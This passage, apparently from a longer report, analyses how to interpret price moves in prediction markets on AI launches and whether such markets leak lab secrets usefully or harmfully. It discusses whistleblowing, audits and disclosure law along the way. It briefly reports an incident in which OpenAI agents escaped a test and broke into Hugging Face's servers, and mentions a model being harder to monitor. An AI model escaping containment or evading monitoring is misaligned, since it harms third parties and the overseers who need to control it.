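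Suppose the jump had taken only $200. If a purchase that small is four times as likely from an uninformed trader as from an insider or people reacting to news, and twice as likely from someone pushing the price, the chance of a launch in the third row falls to about 40%, even though the price has held.

### How much money it takes to move an AI contract

A sudden price move on about $200 of trading is realistic for many AI contracts. In April 2026, Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?* (2026) fell 14.5 points in a day on $141 of trading. Orrery's *GPT-5.6 released by June 30, 2026?* (2026) rose 14 points on $685.

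Miller (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 Release*, gave a direct measure of market depth for a contract on that model's launch by 31 May. On 17 April, it would have taken $5,252 to move the price by 5 points. But the model was already out by then and the price was at 100%, so this figure is weak evidence of the market's depth while the outcome was uncertain.

Polymarket's contracts on Anthropic's stock-market valuation are a more recent example. On 4 November 2026, a Yes share in the leading band cost 68.3 cents and a No share cost 37.3. Buying No at 37.3 cents is equivalent to selling Yes at 62.7, so the gap between the buying and selling prices of Yes was 5.6 cents. In the band from $2 trillion to $2.25 trillion, the best offer to sell Yes was 11.1 cents and the best bid was 3.2, so the site displayed 7%, roughly the midpoint. A bid of 11 cents would have raised the displayed price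 to 11% without a trade.

Thin trading also affects prediction markets outside AI. Baird-Remba (2026) reported in *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket ‘too thin’ for institutional use* that patchy trading causes outsize price moves in contracts on financial events. Experts cited by the Thai news site bangkokbiznews (2026) warned that a few hundred dollars can be enough to steer prices that the media and voters treat as forecasts.

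Low volume doesn't rule out real news. When traders read an announcement, they can withdraw their old offers and post new ones, so the price jumps even though hardly anyone has traded.

### Contracts with other deadlines

A launch by May is also a launch by June, so the June contract should never be cheaper than the May one. Suppose the May contract jumps to 60 cents while the June one stays at 45. A trader can buy Yes in June for 45 cents and No in May for 40. The pair costs 85 cents and pays at least $1. Traders buying this pair will soon push the June price up, so a rise in both contracts is only weak evidence that the buyers had confidential information.

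The difference between the two prices is more useful, because it gives the chance of a launch between the deadlines. Miller reported that in the week before GPT-5.5 came out, the contract for 23 April rose from 64% to 93% and the one for 30 April rose from 89% to 98.9%. The implied chance of a launch from 24 to 30 April therefore fell from 25% to about 6%. Traders already thought a launch in April was likely, and they mostly learned that it would come by 23 April.

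### Approaching deadlines

The price of a launch contract should normally fall as its deadline approaches. If a launch is equally likely on each remaining day, a contract that starts at p₀ with D days left should, with d days left, trade at:

p = 1 − (1 − p₀)^(d/D)

A contract at 20% with 30 days left should fall to about 14% with 20 days left and to 7% with ten. If it is still at 20% with ten days left, the price looks flat on a chart, but traders now think a launch within ten days is as likely as they previously thought a launch within 30 days was.

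Prices can also move sharply in the wrong direction shortly before a market resolves. Miller reported that the contract on Claude Opus 4.7 being released by 30 April fell from 96% to 69% at 2:15 am but soon reached 100%. Anyone who read the drop as a leak about a delay would have been wrong.

*ForesightFlow* points out that contracts with deadlines suit an insider who knows when something will happen. But nearly all AI launch contracts have one, so a deadline doesn't help pick out the suspicious ones.

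### Disputes over wording

A price sometimes moves because traders have changed their minds about how a contract's rules apply, even though they have learned nothing new about the world. *ForesightFlow* describes a contract on whether the US government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein would name Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister. On 18 December 2025, members of Congress released photographs from Epstein's estate, including one of Barak. Two days later the price fell from 53% to 22% over 767 trades, and the next day it was back at 53%. Nechepurenko attributes the swing to an argument about whether a photograph counted as a newly released file.

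The same thing could happen with an AI launch if a lab released a limited preview and traders disagreed about whether it counted. A jump from 20% to 60% might then mean only that more traders had decided the preview counted. The contract could pay out even if the lab released nothing else, so the reader should check the rules, and any recent comments about them, before looking for a leak.

### Bots and professional traders

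Automated traders can make a false move shorter or longer. Rasooly and Rozzi note that bots do a large share of the trading on Manifold and try to exploit mispriced markets, which tends to push prices back. On Polymarket, programs that copy successful wallets can prolong a false move. If one person buys and 20 bots copy the trade within minutes, all 21 purchases reflect one person's opinion, and the copying may keep the price at its new level.

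*ForesightFlow* proposes two measures that could help. The variance ratio compares price changes over 30 minutes with changes over five:

variance ratio = variance of 30-minute changes / (6 × variance of 5-minute changes)

If the price moves at random, the variance ratio is about 1. A higher ratio means small moves tend to continue in the same direction, and a lower one means they tend to reverse. The other measure, two-sidedness, is 1 minus the difference between purchases and sales as a fraction of their total. If traders buy $900 of Yes shares and sell $100, it is 1 − 800/1,000, or 0.2. Nechepurenko expects informed trading to combine a high variance ratio with low two-sidedness, but had not yet trained a system to detect it. Public news and copying bots could also produce this pattern.

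A wallet's history can also be a useful clue. In the Barak market, one wallet accounted for 92.6% of the Yes purchases before the photographs came out. The wallet looks like a professional trader's despite that suspicious share, because it had traded in more than 5,100 markets since 2022.

### What an early launch reveals about the lab

Even if a launch is certain, it may reveal little about the model. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a lab has made a capability breakthrough, and that an early launch is 1.5 times as likely with a breakthrough as without one. This 1.5 is the likelihood ratio. An early launch multiplies the odds of a breakthrough by 1.5, from 1:9 to 1.5:9, which raises the probability from 10% to about 14%.

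A price jump should change the reader's mind even less, because the launch may not happen. If the chance of a launch was 20% before the jump, the same assumptions imply a 14.3% chance of a breakthrough if the launch happens and 8.9% if it doesn't. At the 47.5% chance of a launch from the first calculation, the average is:

0.475 × 14.3% + 0.525 × 8.9% ≈ 11.5%

So the contract's price has tripled, and the reader's belief in a breakthrough should rise from 10% to 11.5%.

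The likelihood ratio is low because labs change launch dates for many reasons. OpenAI brought GPT-5.2 forward because Google had released a strong competitor. A marketing team may want to launch before a conference, or a lab may finally have enough servers.

A breakthrough could even delay a launch. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a report that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model over concerns about safety and AI self-improvement. If labs hold back their most capable models for extra testing, an early launch might be only 0.7 times as likely with a breakthrough as without one. An early launch would then lower the reader's belief in a breakthrough from 10% to about 7%.

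Some contracts are much more informative about capabilities. Suppose a contract depends on whether a lab's next model reaches a very high score on a published test, and the lab is nine times as likely to reach it with a breakthrough as without one. A Yes result would raise the reader's estimate of the chance of a breakthrough from 10% to 50%. Someone looking for capability leaks should therefore pay more attention to a modest, well-supported move in a contract like this than to a big jump in a launch contract.

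### A new market as evidence

The opening of a market can be evidence before anyone has traded. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 2% chance that several labs will make a joint announcement on an obscure topic this month, and then somebody opens a market on that. If people are ten times as likely to open such a market when an announcement is coming, the reader's estimate should rise to about 17%.

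The ratio of ten is reasonable only for a question that few people would think of on their own. Somebody will open a market on the next GPT model whether or not OpenAI is about to release it, so the ratio for that market is close to 1. Even a strange question can be a coincidence, because there are so many markets. In August 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi counted well over 2,000 on Manifold, 504 on Polymarket and 312 on Kalshi.

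On Manifold, the creator's other markets are useful context. Someone who opens dozens a week on AI rumours is probably just curious, but a person's first market deserves more attention if it is about a very specific event. On Kalshi and Polymarket, the company decides what to list, so a new contract may show only that the company expects people to bet on it.

Manifold markets commonly start at the default of 50%, and the first trades can swing the price widely, so the opening price is not evidence of anything. Rasooly and Rozzi left out markets less than a week old for this reason.

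### Why a flat price proves little

A price may stay flat because almost nobody is trading. Orrery's market *Will GPT-6 be released by December 31, 2026?* showed a steady 84% in April, with $35 of trades in a day. Those trades could hardly have revealed much about OpenAI's plans.

The displayed price may also be out of date. Orrery's *GPT-5.6 released by June 5, 2026?* recorded a 41-cent gap between buyers' and sellers' prices. When the gap is that wide, Polymarket displays the price of the last trade, however old, instead of the midpoint.

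Informed traders can also buy without moving the price, as the insiders did with limit orders before the AI extinction statement. To detect them, the reader has to look at the order book and the size of the buyers' holdings.

Sometimes nobody with the relevant knowledge trades. *ForesightFlow* describes markets that price an outcome near 99% until the opposite happens. If anyone knew the outcome in advance, they didn't bet enough to change the price.

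### A short checklist

1. Read the contract's rules and check for a dispute about their wording.
2. Look for public news from before the jump, including leaks from the lab's own products.
3. Check how much money moved the price and how wide the gap is between buyers and sellers.
4. See who bought, how long they have been trading, and whether later buyers were copying them.
5. Wait to see whether the price holds, but don't treat this as proof.
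6. Compare contracts with other deadlines and allow for the normal fall as a deadline approaches.
7. Estimate the chance of each cause and the chance of the event under each, then add up the products.
8. Ask how much more likely the event would be if the lab had made a breakthrough. If the answer is "not much", the jump says little about what its models can do.

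## Whether leaks through markets serve the public or harm security

Some people think the public should learn much more about AI labs from prediction markets. A post on the forum LessWrong suggested subsidising the most important markets so that voters and policymakers could follow what happens inside the labs. Its author argued that markets combine public information and also draw out what insiders know, but warned that dangerous secrets could leak and that people might behave worse if they expected leaks.

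A sponsor subsidises a market by offering to trade with anyone at a price that initially reflects little information. The sponsor expects to lose money to better-informed traders and treats the loss as the cost of a better forecast.

In an early 2026 *Mantic Monday* post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander says that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for people who want information, because it should only make prices more accurate. This is usually right in the short run, but the insiders who knew about the AI extinction statement agreed to hold the price down. People who keep losing to insiders may also stop trading, which would leave the insiders with nobody to bet against.

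Leaks through prediction markets can help the public only if the public knows too little about the labs, employees have the missing information, markets reward them for revealing it, and someone acts on the prices.

### What the public is missing

The public knows too little about AI labs. The nonprofit evaluator METR shared its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had complained that OpenAI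 had not published the risk assessments it had promised, including on the danger of losing control of its models.

Employees know some of the missing information but often can't talk about it. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, had to choose in 2024 between signing a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and losing nearly $2 million in equity. He refused to sign, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

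But even employees don't know the answers to some of the most important questions. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found that Anthropic had admitted to investors that it noticed a past acceleration in its research only afterwards. Nobody could have leaked that acceleration while it was happening. At best, a market could have averaged the guesses of people who had seen the data, which would still have been worth something.

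### What a market pays people to reveal

The argument that leaks through markets serve the public is weakest on whether markets reward the right leaks. Many important questions never produce a public fact that could settle a contract. Alexander lists questions that he thinks important disagreements depend on, including whether AI will be misaligned (pursue goals its makers did not intend), and notes that many are distant, conditional on other events or hard to settle. Traders bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit, and the people who ruled on it changed sides several times. It would be much harder to agree on whether a model is dangerous.

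Profit also determines which secrets come out. An employee who knows when a model will launch and that it deceived its testers will find an actively traded contract only on the launch date. Even a bet that the launch will be delayed wouldn't reveal the reason.

A sponsor could try to fix this by funding a market on a safety question, but it would have to make the bet worth the risk. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 10% chance of getting caught and losing $1 million in pay and shares. The expected loss is $100,000, so the bet has to offer at least that much.

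Suppose the sponsor uses an automated market maker like Manifold's and gives it L dollars, which become L Yes shares and L No shares. The price starts at 50%. An insider who buys Yes until the price reaches p makes this profit if the event happens:

profit = L × (1 − √((1 − p)/p))

An employee who pushes the price to 95% earns 0.77L, so the sponsor has to put up about $130,000 for this one contract. The employee also needs about $436,000 to stake, which few people have.

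These numbers are invented, and some people leak for far less, as the insiders in the extinction market did when they played for points. But a subsidy would work best on employees who haven't thought hard about getting caught, and it would pay them to break their employment contracts and probably the exchange's rules.

The LessWrong post also notes that people have little reason to buy a contract that pays out after a catastrophe in which money may be worthless. A trader who thinks a catastrophe is 20% likely, and expects to be able to spend the winnings in only a quarter of those cases, should pay no more than 5 cents for a contract worth a dollar. The price would make the danger look much smaller than the trader believes it is.

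The post also asks whether such markets would make the labs' staff even richer. They have the best information and may have the best AI systems to trade with, and the money they win comes from everyone else.

### Who acts on a price

The LessWrong post says that prediction markets have influenced big decisions, for example the replacement of Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate in 2024. Party leaders and donors had also watched Biden's debate with Donald Trump, so it is hard to tell how much the prices mattered.

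Alexander used to argue that large, lightly regulated prediction markets would revolutionise society. Now that they exist, he writes, "I don't feel revolutionized." In January 2026 traders gave Iran's supreme leader a 20% chance of losing power by the end of the month. Alexander found the figure useful for judging how serious the protests there were, but news articles about the protests didn't mention it. He wonders whether people haven't yet recognised the markets' value, whether probabilities rarely change what anyone does, or whether the platforms offer markets on the wrong questions.

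METR's report got a much stronger response. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says it persuaded many people that advanced AI would arrive sooner. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Three weeks after METR's report came out, a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted version. The committee could do this because METR had named a company, estimated how fast its research was going and said who held the missing evidence. A politician who sees a market price jump doesn't know whom to question or what evidence to request.

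### What rivals and governments could learn

Rival labs and foreign governments can see a price as soon as the public can, and they can probably make more use of it. A researcher at a rival lab can compare the price with gossip, job moves and the lab's own experimental results. Most of the public won't notice the price. The bets before military strikes showed that an enemy can learn something useful from a price or a wallet within hours.

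But a price contains very little information. When an event that seemed 20% likely becomes certain, an observer gains log₂(1/0.2), or about 2.3 bits, slightly more than two yes-or-no answers provide. Ten launch contracts with different deadlines can reveal at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, because they have only 11 possible combined outcomes. A four-page memo contains thousands of bits, and a model's weights, the numbers set by training, contain trillions. Somebody who steals the weights can run the model, but no set of contracts could reveal them.

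A suspicious bet reveals less than a stolen document would. But even a single bit of information about a lab's capabilities can help persuade a rival to attempt something, as the Navier–Stokes rumour did. A leaked date can also spoil a lab's announcement, as Hendrycks feared would happen to the extinction statement.

### Prying and tampering

A market also gives people a reason to look for secrets they would otherwise ignore. Twelve hours before the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize announcement, a large bet raised the winner's price on Polymarket from 4% to 73%. Many people suspected an insider, but Alexander thinks an interview with the trader fits a different explanation, that the trader found an early draft of the announcement in a part of the Nobel website that wasn't meant to be public. The trader made about $70,000. The same temptation would apply to outsiders searching an AI lab's web pages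 and to staff who can open files they don't need.

Some people manipulate the source that settles a bet instead of seeking information about the outcome. One Polymarket contract depended on whether a war map from a respected research institute would show that Russia had captured the town of Myrnohrad. A few hours before the deadline, the map showed a Russian advance that had not happened. The contract paid out, the advance disappeared from the map, and the institute fired a member of staff.

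This would be a serious problem for contracts on safety tests. An evaluator who had bet that a model would pass could choose easier questions, and one who had bet that it would fail could rerun the test until it did. Colleagues who knew that such contracts existed would have to wonder whether each surprising result had been manipulated. The harm could easily outweigh the value of anything the public learned from the price.

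### The cost of tighter secrecy

A lab that fears bets may show its secrets to fewer people. Suppose 500 employees can see a safety test, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of betting on it. The chance of at least one bet is about 39%. If the lab cuts the list to 20 people, the chance falls to 2%. But suppose each reader also has a 1% chance of noticing a serious mistake in the test. The chance that somebody notices falls from over 99% to 18%. (These numbers are invented, and the lab could do better by choosing the 20 people most likely to spot a mistake.)

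A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it is to agree on what safety staff may share, even when no betting is involved. In autumn 2026 the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had worked on its investigation of a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

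OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" after finding that they had violated clear policies on sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not say what the three had done.

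The researchers deny that they did anything outside their jobs. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, answer the accusations they had heard:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which was investigating the incident. He says the company told him that he lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. The letter says that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation as it went along, and that he tried to follow them.
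- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do, and that she reported it within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident.
- Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. He says that senior people knew about this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

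Both sides could be partly right, since someone can act in good faith and still break a rule. Without the details, outsiders can't tell whether the rules were clear at the time. The researchers mainly worry that colleagues who don't know what is allowed will stop talking to outside safety experts. If they do, the dismissals could harm safety work whichever account is true.

OpenAI's dismissal of an employee for prediction market bets in February was a simpler matter than the case of Korbak, whose job included talking to METR. No one's job at a lab includes betting on Polymarket, so a rule against such bets does not hinder safety work. But a lab afraid of leaks for profit might also restrict the conversations its safety researchers need.

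### A contract on a dangerous threshold

The most useful contract for the public might be one on whether a lab's unreleased model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets such a threshold. Zinner explains that the company can meet it either by building a model able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by observing or expecting a doubling in the pace of progress (two years of ordinary progress in one), with AI plausibly causing a substantial part of it.

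Suppose that in early October 2026 Polymarket had listed a contract on whether Anthropic would have a model past this threshold by the end of the year, and that the contract traded at 20 cents.

The best-informed people would have been the staff who tracked the pace of research, a few executives, the lawyers preparing the company's sale of shares, and METR's researchers, who were working at Anthropic until late October. All of them had a lot to lose, and a bet would have given a financial stake in the answer to the people whose judgement the public most needed to trust. Most of the trading would probably have come from engineers with partial knowledge and outsiders with none.

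Settling the contract would have been a mess:

| Date (2026) | Document | Position on the threshold | Result if an announcement is enough | Result if a model must have crossed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Signs point to less than a doubling | Not yet | Not yet |
| 5 November | METR's review of that report | The July models may plausibly have crossed it | Not yet | Disputed |
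| 9 November | Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" | Not yet | Not yet |
| 10 November | Anthropic's amended share prospectus | Met, because of expected future models and the overall pace | Yes | Disputed |

The second row comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and the others from Zinner. All four positions could be correct, because one document covered a single model and another described where Anthropic expected its research to go, but traders would still have had a lot to argue about.

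Letting METR settle the bet would not have solved this. METR calculated that the figures in Anthropic's private report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just below the threshold of 2. Its own later estimate was about 2, but it said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. The payout would have depended on a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate, and METR could not have published most of the evidence for its ruling.

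If the price had jumped to 70 cents in October, the public would have learned that Anthropic was probably about to declare the threshold met, but not how fast the research was going, which models were responsible or what precautions the company was taking. The warning also would not have come very early, because Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold and said a week later that it had.

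A rival would have learned that AI could probably double the pace of research at a leading lab, but not how Anthropic did it. A lab that had doubted this was possible might then have spent more on automating its own work. OpenAI, which was already measuring how much its agents helped its researchers, would have learned less than a lab further behind.

The contract would have worked worst if the lab had wanted to hide the truth. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a lab has crossed a threshold. A lab that has crossed it announces this before the deadline 60% of the time, and one that hasn't announces it 5% of the time, perhaps out of caution. A contract on the announcement is then worth:

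0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5% = 16 cents

Now suppose an employee knows that the lab has crossed the threshold and that the lab plans to say nothing. The employee can profit by betting No. If the employee buys enough No to push the price close to zero, outsiders will conclude that no announcement is coming. They should then lower their estimate of the probability that the lab has crossed the threshold from 20% to 0.08/0.84, or 9.5%. The trade makes the price more accurate about the announcement, but it also makes the public less worried about the threshold even though the lab has crossed it.

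A market that depends on a lab's announcement can therefore reveal early only what the lab would disclose anyway. For a market to expose a secret the lab means to keep, someone else would have to find out the truth and publish it.

### Laws, auditors, filings and the press

California's SB 53 requires the leading AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on transparency and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Unlike a market, a law can require developers to disclose particular facts whether or not anyone can profit from them.

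These laws have large gaps. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the break-in, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Moses points out that developers write most of the required disclosures themselves. California has since passed two laws on AI audits, but neither requires labs to be audited.

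The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Officials must protect trade secrets in these reports, so the regulator can learn about a problem without telling rivals. But the public has to trust the regulator to act.

An employee with a safety concern would usually do more good by reporting it than by betting on it. A report can include documents and reasons, and it doesn't involve taking money from strangers. But legal protection for reporting is patchy. Sayidali and colleagues note that ordinary whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worry AI researchers are still legal. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of employees it protects.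 If anyone is tempted to leak through a market because the official routes are too risky, better whistleblower protection would be a more direct remedy than a subsidised market.

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how much more an outside reviewer can learn. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people inside the company for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

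METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's main capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the current acceleration. A market price can't separate the size of an effect from its cause, or show how uncertain each estimate is.

The lab still controls how much such a review reveals. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment, although METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic could veto publication of an earlier review, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic redacted nothing from that review, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report.

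Anthropic said its redactions in November protected information that could speed up other developers, a reasonable concern that people also have about leaks through markets. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland refused to give the missing material to the parliamentary committee, but accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied under the same title that day, 4 December, asking for a confidential copy within a week. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that labs put competition ahead of public safety.

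Byrne's request would let a committee or a regulator read a secret document without publishing it. A market can't limit disclosure in this way, because its price informs either everyone or no one.

Anthropic made its clearest statement about its threshold in a document for investors. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a planned sale of 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, or about $60 billion in total. A company can be sued for misleading investors about something important, so it has a strong reason to disclose risks it might otherwise keep quiet about. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. But anyone could compare the successive versions and see that Anthropic had removed a line saying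 no current model exceeded the threshold.

The press can publish a secret without the lab's permission and explain the reasons behind it. On 1 September The Information reported concerns that OpenAI's Astra model was harder to monitor, a more important safety secret than any a market is known to have leaked. The three dismissed researchers, who deny being the source, say the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. So a leak about safety can also hinder safety work, though the public had good reason to want this information.

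A market has two advantages over all of these. An employee can use it without finding a journalist or a lawyer, and the price is available at once. Those advantages matter most for launch dates, which the public has the least need to know early.

### Markets inside a company

A lab could also use its employees' knowledge by running a prediction market that only they can see. Google started one in 2005 to forecast events such as product launches and office openings. Employees bet with play money and could win small prizes. The economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz found that internal markets at Google, Ford and a third company beat the companies' own expert forecasts, reducing the average squared error by up to 25%. Prices in Google's market were biased toward outcomes that were good for the company, although such errors generally shrank as traders gained experience.

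An AI lab could let its staff bet on whether a model will pass an outside evaluation, or whether anyone will find a serious flaw within 60 days of its release. The lab could settle these bets using confidential facts, which avoids the biggest obstacle to a public contract on safety. Junior employees could also express doubts without contradicting their managers in a meeting. If the price of the bet on a serious flaw rose to 40% a week before a launch, the lab could delay the launch and find out why.

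The optimism at Google could also appear in a lab's internal market, because staff own shares in the company and may not want to believe that its next model is unsafe. Evaluators would have to stay out of markets on their own tests, for the same reason as in a public market. Managers could ignore a worrying price, but a lab could make that harder by letting an outside evaluator or a regulator see the market too.

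The price on a lab's internal prediction market would be a secret that somebody could sell. It would combine what hundreds of employees know into a single number, and any employee who saw it could place a matching bet on Polymarket. Google allegedly had a similar problem with its search data. A lab could hide the price from most of its staff, but people who can't see the price will find it harder to correct when it is wrong.
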